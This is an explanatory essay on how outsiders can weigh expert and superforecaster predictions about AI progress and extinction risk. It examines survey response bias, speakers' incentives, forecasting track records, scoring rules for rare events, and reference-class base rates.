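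Even if AI Impacts answered every criticism of its questions, the critics would still be missing from its sample. Grace knows of a few who avoid the survey because of their opinions. In the next round, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this is.

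### How far the missing answers could move the result

In the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked a critic for a numerical estimate of the bias. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on its size.

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an extremely bad long-run outcome. Respondents were 15% of those contacted, so these people make up about 6% of everyone contacted (0.15 × 38%). If all of the roughly 15,700 non-respondents would have given less than 10%, the true share is 6%. The highest share on any of the questions was 51%, which the same calculation reduces to 8%. Based on the response rate alone, it's therefore possible that more than nine in ten of the researchers contacted put the chance below 10%.

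But this bound is much too harsh. For the true share to be 6%, every worried researcher must have answered the e-mail, compared with only about one in ten of the others. No survey gets a 100% response from thousands of strangers, least of all when the invitation doesn't mention the thing that worries them. Plenty of people ignore such e-mails for dull reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when people she doesn't know ask her to do more work. (If we assumed instead that all the non-respondents were worried, the share would be 91%, which is no more believable.)

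A more reasonable test is to assume that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others. The odds of a respondent being worried would then be double the odds for everyone contacted. A share of 38% is odds of 38 to 62, and halving them gives 19 to 62, or about 23%. The 51% would fall to 34%. Even this may overstate the bias, since the largest difference in response rates that Grace and colleagues found, between academics and people in industry, was about a factor of two.

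We can also add back the people most likely to resemble Dietterich, the 492 who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 38% to 32%. So an outsider can reasonably believe that a substantial minority of published AI researchers, perhaps a quarter to a half, give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

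Non-response is a bigger problem for comparisons between rounds. In the latest rise, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment went from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% grew only from about 47% in 2023, across the three versions of the question, to 51% in the later round. The median doubled because that share crossed one half. A four-point rise could easily come from a change in who replied, especially as the response rate had fallen by a third. Some of the increase may be a real change of mind, but the survey can't show how much.

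The critic in that discussion proposed paying perhaps $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers, hoping a larger fraction would respond. AI Impacts mentions paying some people much more as a way to estimate the remaining bias. If the better-paid group gave noticeably lower probabilities, that would be good evidence that the usual sample is too worried.

Higher pay wouldn't bring in people who are never invited. Mitchell points out that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors may care more about present harms than about extinction. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less at the venues that AI Impacts uses. This could affect forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, since among the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*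 (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than staff of the leading companies. That is a small group, but the difference is a reason not to assume that every gap in the sample makes the results too dramatic.

### Tournament volunteers and panel members

The 2023 AI Impacts survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The XPT, a 2022 tournament on global disasters, ran from June to October and asked for dozens of forecasts. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Few busy experts would agree to that much work, and those who did were unusual in a way that affects what an outsider should infer from their forecasts.

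About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. We can't tell from attendance whether the movement made someone worried or the worry came first. Either way, including so many attendees would tend to raise the experts' median estimate of the risk.

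The presence of effective altruists among the tournament's AI experts probably doesn't fully explain their estimates. Those experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, while the much broader AI Impacts sample gave 5% or more. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it shows that a group doesn't have to be full of effective altruists to give an estimate of a few per cent.

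Another reader of the announcement gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Losses on that scale can change the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 experts start a tournament, and 60 put the risk at 1% while 40 put it at 10%, so the median is 1%. If 40 of the first group and 11 of the second leave, 20 and 29 remain, and the median becomes 10%. If the same 51 departures had come from the two groups in proportion to their size, the median would still be 1%.

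We don't know that anything like this happened in the XPT. One participant said they engaged less than they wanted because of the workload and fading motivation, neither of which has an obvious connection with views on AI. But another said they kept going partly because they shared the organisers' reasons for wanting more forecasting. The reader who reported the dropout rates suspects that experts who volunteer for something so odd are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that humanity may go extinct. The reader suggested checking this with personality tests and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

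For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute sought people with high standing in several fields. When it reported on the first three waves, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, mostly at top-20 institutions. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

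This mixture allows a test that was impossible with the XPT's experts. If enthusiasm for AI, or money from it, drove the forecasts, people from industry should expect faster progress than economists do. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32. Chance would produce about 20, so any real differences between the groups are probably small. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few for us to learn much about those companies' staff. And an economist who agrees to forecast AI every month may already take it more seriously than most economists. The institute's account describes who is on the panel but not how many people refused to join.

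Sarma and colleagues note that LEAP can track how individuals change their minds because it questions the same people repeatedly. This avoids the uncertainty about AI Impacts' jump from 5% to 10%, provided panelists don't drop out. But repeated questioning can't correct for a panel that was unusual from the start.

### Beliefs that lead people into the field

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think an AI Impacts survey would lean one way even if every AI researcher in the world answered. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that one of the main reasons people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce this belief. Someone who believes the technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might go terribly wrong. They see a similar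 effect among forecasters, since people already worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

The argument is stronger for early arrival than for catastrophe. People who expect little from AI have less reason to spend a career on it, so the field probably contains too many believers in rapid progress. But people who think advanced AI may kill everyone have a strong reason not to build it, and those who do build it have a reason not to want to believe this. Both pressures would lower the field's estimates of catastrophe. We can't tell from the argument alone whether they outweigh the effect of having too many believers in rapid progress.

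A shared belief is not necessarily a bias either. Seismologists presumably worry about earthquakes more than most people do, partly because worried people study seismology and partly because seismologists know more about earthquakes. That AI researchers take AI seriously is weak evidence, because either selection or knowledge could explain it. Researchers' views are more informative when they go against the tendency of their own field.

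### What the speakers stand to gain

The first kind of interest is commercial. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's newly released model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A claim like that can attract customers and investors, so Brockman had a reason to make it whether or not it was true.

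Suppose a company president would drop such a hint 90% of the time if AGI were arriving and 60% of the time if it weren't. The Bayes factor is 1.5, so the hint should move an outsider's estimate only slightly. For an engineer with nothing to sell, who would say the same thing 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't, the factor is 6. If Brockman would say it no matter what, the factor is 1, as with the colleague who carries an umbrella every day. His remark should then leave the estimate unchanged, though readers who dislike hype sometimes mistakenly lower theirs.

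A commercial motive might also help explain why leaders' public predictions are so much bolder than those of LEAP's experts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. But Amodei sees unreleased systems that most panelists don't, which could also explain the difference. Self-interest explains the AI Impacts results much less well, because academics and people in industry gave the same median probability of extinction, and industry was under-represented.

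Critics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention proposals to restrict the open release of AI models. These would be costly for companies that benefit from open models, so such companies gain if legislators ignore forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have their reputations at stake, because they publish under the title *AI as Normal Technology* and would look foolish if AI turned out not to be normal. This might make them quicker to notice why forecasts could be too high than why they could be too low. But it has no bearing on whether they are right that extinction by AI has no close precedent from which to estimate its frequency, since anyone can check that argument without knowing who made it.

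AI Impacts has interests of its own, since its funders include Open Philanthropy and others that support effective altruism. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little need to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts rigs its results, but a weaker one to the milder point that funders who worry about extinction will pay for surveys that ask about it.

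Social rewards can work the same way as money. Narayanan and Kapoor say that claiming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. This could explain some public statements, but it is a poor explanation for the AI Impacts figures, because AI Impacts told people it would anonymise the results, so they had little reason to expect their answers to impress anyone.

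Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, at least as evidence of what the speaker believes. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he denied this was a marketing stunt and said many executives express more fear in private than in the press. A desire to promote Anthropic can hardly explain why he left it and accused it of recklessness.

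But a sincere person can be wrong, and resigning in public has benefits as well as drawbacks. Coxon's post had 24.1 million views within two days. The employees who worry most are the most likely to resign with a warning, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to quit to say so. Public resignations would therefore sound alarming even if nearly everyone who stayed was calm.

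Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). (The newspaper's summary shortens this to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.) Hubinger's statement is awkward for his employer, but it isn't purely against his interest, because his job is to make AI systems follow human values, and that job matters more if AI is dangerous. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

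Coxon's claim about his colleagues is easier to test than his forecast. An anonymous survey of everyone at one of these companies, with a high response rate, would show whether most employees share his fear or only those who speak up do.

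## Check whether the forecasters are good at this kind of question

Coxon and Hubinger may be sincere, and they know far more about AI than most people who read their warnings, but that doesn't make them good at predicting its future. A mechanic can know how engines work and still be bad at predicting car sales. Before relying on a forecast, an outsider should find out how well experts like them have done on similar questions.

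### When experience makes people good at predicting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The subject must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players have both, while people who forecast politics years ahead have little of either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political and economic experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

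Tetlock's later tournaments did find people who predict well. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and they earn the title purely by their scores. A typical tournament question is whether a country will enter a recession in the next year, so the title is good evidence of skill at short-range questions with clear answers and plenty of precedents, but that skill may not carry over to questions about AI.

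Some parts of AI forecasting meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Sarma and colleagues say that trends in computing power are among the inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) also tend to rise in recognisable ways, and a forecaster learns within months whether a prediction was right. But forecasters don't get to practise on the same benchmark for long. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, once the best systems get nearly everything right, and forecasters then have to start again with a new test.

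Forecasts of effects on jobs, revenue and public opinion get slower feedback, and there is less data to learn from. Forecasters of human-level AI can at least practise on smaller steps towards it. Catastrophe is even harder to practise on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes it as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that even the smaller steps are hard to find.

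### The first results from the XPT

The best test so far of forecasters who also gave views on catastrophe comes from the 2022 XPT. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, and 38 of those questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. For four measures of AI progress, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

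| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
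| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'. That would be a Bayes factor of roughly 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress.

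The four results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models improved all of them. A single row of the table gives a factor of between 2 and 4, and the combined factor is probably closer to that than to 65. So the experts' record on AI was better, but the four results count as roughly one or two pieces of evidence.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast,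 and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. AI experts may have understood something that superforecasters missed, but the same results could come from specialists who are always optimistic about their own technology and sometimes work in a field that advances quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the bottom 3% of the field, so practice or knowledge clearly helped in some way.

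Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions favour simple rules. When someone forecasts a measurable quantity a year or two ahead, an outsider can usefully ask what the existing trend would predict and why the forecast differs from it.

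Trend extrapolation is less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Extending the trend in past benchmark scores can predict next year's score, but there is no agreed score at which machines can do every job. Forecasters have to choose that score themselves, and the trend's past accuracy doesn't help them choose it.

### Newer forecasts, and errors in both directions

Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as the XPT's did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on difficult benchmarks in two contests organised by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, one in 2021 and one for 2023. It adds that AI experts underestimated progress even more. If so, the XPT's ranking of the two groups on AI may not hold generally. The researchers who answer the AI Impacts survey made the same kind of mistake in mid-2022, when they expected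 AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but OpenAI released ChatGPT within months.

The LEAP panel started in 2025, after these errors were known, but still repeated them. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later scores could be lower because the benchmark's organisers change the problems over time, but the institute will count this result, so the answer to its question can't fall below 33%.

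The experts expected this progress to take five years and it took a few weeks, but their forecast was off by only about three problems. A reader points out below the post that the section had just 15 problems, and that the four leading models had each solved one when the survey took place. The experts' 14% therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before. The experts were too cautious, but a test this small can make a modest improvement look dramatic.

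A larger test gave a similar result in 2026. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise experts expected over eight months had happened in eighteen days. This was an interim result, with most of the year still to run, and METR measured only software tasks.

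The panel's superforecasters seem to have learned from such results. In the same wave, their median forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the experts' was 2030. An outsider therefore shouldn't mechanically adjust superforecasters' current forecasts upwards because of what superforecasters believed in 2022.

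People who already expect rapid progress have a more mixed record. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the coming year, and 421 did. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

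| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
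| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right. The group overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern, but underestimated progress on two other benchmarks and predicted barely half of the companies' actual revenue. The SWE-bench error may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that faulty tests reject some correct solutions. The low revenue forecast is surprising, because these people were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group of forecasters. They also underestimated a risk, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger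 from medium to high during the year, which it did.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for that year and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but Epoch AI's figures show that the best score was still below that at the end of the year. Self-grading would normally be a reason for suspicion, but here the group's findings were unfavorable to its own forecast.

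Much older predictions were wrong by decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that the experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because a distinguished researcher names it. It is weaker evidence about today's panels, whose members are different people and can work from measured trends of a kind Simon didn't have.

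### Why the record helps more with arrival than with catastrophe

Simon expected too much of AI, but since 2021 experts and superforecasters have repeatedly expected too little, at least on benchmarks. So past over-optimism isn't a general reason for an outsider to treat the chance of human-level AI within a few years as negligible.

It doesn't follow that early arrival is likely. Benchmarks test short, tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and a system can improve at them much faster than at a whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in "AI as Normal Technology" about a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, but say we can't even use such exams to predict whether AI will replace workers.

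This is also why two people with equally good records can disagree by decades about human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, with the later group ahead by a margin too small to be meaningful. Epoch AI's review contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks matter, so both could predict next year's scores correctly without either having to change his mind.

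In 2030, the XPT will provide a better test of early arrival. One of its questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%), so an outsider will learn almost nothing about which group to trust.

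The track record is even less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An outsider who wants to follow the better forecasters on extinction therefore can't tell from this test whether their estimates are higher or lower than the others'.

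The test may have been too weak to find a real connection. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and the participants were a fairly skilled group. Also, if worried and unworried people expect the same benchmark scores and hydrogen prices in 2025, then the 2025 results can't show which of them is right about 2100. To separate them, organisers need near-term questions that the two sides answer differently because of their views on extinction, and these have proved hard to write.

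The errors about AI progress have some bearing on the risk of catastrophe because, if powerful AI arrives earlier than expected, there is less time to make it safe. Anyone who believed the slower forecasts therefore has some reason to raise their estimate of the risk. How much they should raise it depends on how dangerous such systems would be and how well people would respond, and a higher score in mathematics doesn't settle either question.

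### Could a track record expose exaggerated tail risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an enormous track record wouldn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. Extinction is a tail risk, a harmful but unlikely outcome. They say a forecaster can greatly exaggerate such risks and still look excellent, because most questions aren't about rare events.

AI as Normal Technology gives an example of two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. So does G, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but the paper calculates that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives each forecaster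 the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Under the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error, we would need about a trillion.

The first number comes from a short calculation:

1. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so F and G differ on only 1% of the questions.
2. On those questions, F's average advantage is also small, on the order of 0.01.
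3. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.
4. Luck makes the average scores vary, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. To detect a difference of 0.0001, we need roughly 1/0.0001² questions, which is a hundred million.

This is correct as a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. If we ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the questions on which F and G agree no longer dilute the advantage. It stays at around 0.01, so the same reasoning gives 1/0.01², or about 10,000 forecasts, which is ten thousand times fewer than before.

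Telling which forecaster is better gets easier still if F and G answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do. In the original example they have separate sets of events, so one may score worse because of a less predictable set. Shared questions remove that source of luck. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. F gives each event a 0.1% chance and so expects one to happen, while G gives each 1% and expects ten. Under the logarithmic rule, F scores higher if three or fewer happen, which has about a 98% chance. If G's 1% were the true probability instead, G would score higher about 99% of the time. In either case, the right forecaster would also get the better Brier score more than nine times in ten.

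We can sometimes check forecasts without a rival forecaster for comparison. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they call systematic exaggeration of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". Organisers could realistically collect enough questions to detect forecasters who give a 1% chance to events whose real chance is 1 in 1,000. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take far more questions.

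Nobody has collected such a record for AI forecasters. The XPT has 38 resolved questions in total, many of them about ordinary quantities such as prices. The events would also have to be unrelated, which is difficult because one war or pandemic can trigger several disasters at once. For now, an outsider who sees a good overall score shouldn't assume that the forecaster's small probabilities are accurate.

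Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind. In their example, someone with an excellent record on elections announces that aliens will land within a year, and that record is no reason to believe the announcement. A thousand well-judged forecasts of coups, earthquakes and bank failures might show that a person handles small probabilities sensibly, but extinction caused by AI would be unlike any of those events. The objection is much weaker for forecasts that AI will reach its milestones early. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting when AI reaches some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

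They also think that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, giving zero probability to something that happens incurs an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range. But this distorts forecasts less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one, but it is what her credence should be. She should therefore be nearly as careful as someone who is sure of the higher figure.

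In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor said that people should prefer forecasting specialists' estimates of extinction risk, if they trust such forecasts at all, because past research found domain experts less accurate. The XPT results, published the next year, didn't support this. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. This is a reason not to side with the superforecasters automatically, but it isn't evidence that the experts are right about extinction.

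### Whether outsiders can judge a track record at all

So far the outsider has relied on institutes to collect the forecasts, score them and explain which ones matter. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) doubts that novices can use track records to choose between experts who disagree. He argues that in long-running disputes, the experts also disagree about who was right in the past and whether those cases resemble the present one. During the COVID pandemic, for instance, people argued over whether epidemiologists or economists had the relevant expertise, and judging that also takes expertise. Levy adds that when a record is clear enough for anyone to read, people use it and the dispute ends. A dispute that is still going therefore probably lacks such a clear record.

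Levy's objection applies only partly to AI forecasting. An outsider can learn that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that most forecasters had thought this very unlikely, without understanding the proofs. The argument about lasting disputes is also weaker where the record is new. The XPT's forecasts had no outcomes until recently, so people could hardly have used them to settle disputes. The objection is stronger on the question of relevance. Lifland and Erdil can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about what the scores mean for human-level AI, and a novice who picks a side on that question is judging the technical dispute itself.

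Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, is more hopeful. He points out that a novice can average the experts' forecasts instead of choosing one expert, giving more weight to those with smaller past errors. Mathematicians have proved that some such methods do almost as well as the best expert in the group, whatever happens. The average gap per question is at most proportional to √(ln M / T), where M is the number of experts and T the number of questions. The novice needs a series of questions, everyone's forecasts in advance, and outcomes she can check for herself.

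The guarantee is weak for short records. With the XPT's 169 participants and 38 resolved questions, √(ln 169 / 38) is about 0.37, where 1 is the largest possible error on a question. A novice could do nearly that well by answering 50% every time. The formula gives the worst case, and real results would usually be better, but halving the gap takes four times as many questions. One-off events such as the arrival of HLMI have no series of questions.

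Short records are also misleading because some people in a large group will do well by luck. If 421 people guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, we would expect four or five of them to get at least nine right and look skilled. It is therefore safer to judge by a whole group's performance, or by one person's results over several tournaments, than by the record of last year's winner.

Experts can make this mistake about each other. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang used a computer to simulate scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin repeatedly and could see how accurate the others' predictions had been. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those with the best records, the group became less accurate. A few had been lucky early, the rest moved towards them, and soon everyone's views were so similar that no one could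 tell from the records who was best. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone.

Huang's model is about scientists who influence one another. An outsider who only listens doesn't cause the damage that this influence does, but both benefit from waiting for a longer record. However, waiting has a downside that depends on the forecast. The next large set of XPT results is due in 2030, too late to help anyone who wants to prepare for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028.

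## Weigh your own sense that the outcome is implausible

An outsider who can't wait for a longer track record will probably rely on gut reaction. Human extinction, or machines doing every job within two years, sounds absurd to most people, and that feels like a reason to ignore anyone who gives either one a 10% chance. Sometimes it is a good reason, depending on where the sense of absurdity comes from.

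### Where disbelief comes from

An outcome can seem implausible because it conflicts with well-tested knowledge. If an inventor announces an engine that runs forever without fuel, an outsider can dismiss it without looking at the plans, because it would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century. An outcome can also seem implausible because it has a low base rate, meaning it has rarely happened in similar cases. No law of physics stops a friend's new company from becoming worth a billion dollars, but very few new companies ever do. Or an outcome can seem implausible merely because it is unlike anything the person has seen, which makes it hard to picture.

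Outcomes that conflict with tested knowledge or have a low base rate come true less often than others, so both features are evidence against an outcome. Unfamiliarity alone isn't evidence against it. In 1900 most people would have found it equally hard to picture someone flying across the Atlantic and someone travelling to the centre of the Earth. Two pilots made the flight in 1919, and nobody has come close to making the other journey. Because both ideas seemed equally strange, their strangeness was no guide to which would happen (its Bayes factor was about 1).

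It may be true that most unfamiliar things never happen. That is a claim about a base rate, so the way to use it is to find the relevant past cases and count them. Someone who lowers their credence because of the base rate and then lowers it again because the outcome feels strange has counted the same evidence twice.

Unlike a perpetual motion machine, human-level AI can't violate a law of nature, because human brains are physical objects that already do the same work. Very early arrival could still conflict with what engineers know about how fast companies can build chip factories and power stations, and that would be a valid objection because someone could check the numbers. No law protects humans from extinction either, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. So an outsider's disbelief in either outcome counts for much only if it rests mainly on base rates.

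### The reference class problem

A base rate needs a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurance as an example in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. The choice of class changes the estimate by perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

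Choosing a reference class gets harder as events become less like earlier ones. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still be compared with failed negotiations, states' withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit did, though they say the difference is one of degree. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

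Forecasters can sometimes manage without close precedents if they have a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe would hit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI are guesses. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence, and a forecast about AI shouldn't get more respect just because it includes a number.

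A reader's comment below the essay replies that uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones. If no reference class supports a 10% chance of extinction, none supports one in a million either. Someone who concludes from the lack of precedent that there is practically no risk is treating an empty class as if it contained a million cases in which nothing went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake, since they say that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high but that we can't know. They also argue that the burden of proof lies with people who want governments to restrict freedom. That may be right, but it concerns what a government can justify to its citizens. It doesn't give an outsider who is only deciding what to believe a reason to favour the low figure.

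The alien example also persuades partly because we have good reason to think a landing is unlikely. No landing has ever been confirmed, and no one has seen a spacecraft on its way. AI companies, by contrast, are openly trying to build human-level AI. If thousands of astronomers gave aliens a 10% chance of landing, most people would want to know what the astronomers had seen. The example gives an outsider good reason not to accept a probability given without reasons, but little reason to assume that the true probability is tiny.

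Freitas Groff (2023) shows how much the choice of class matters by working out what several classes imply about the chance that AGI causes extinction by 2070. The answers ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Freitas Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as a vanishingly small chance of an enormous loss, but that most of the classes don't make extinction more likely than not. This is fair, though other classes could give an even wider range.

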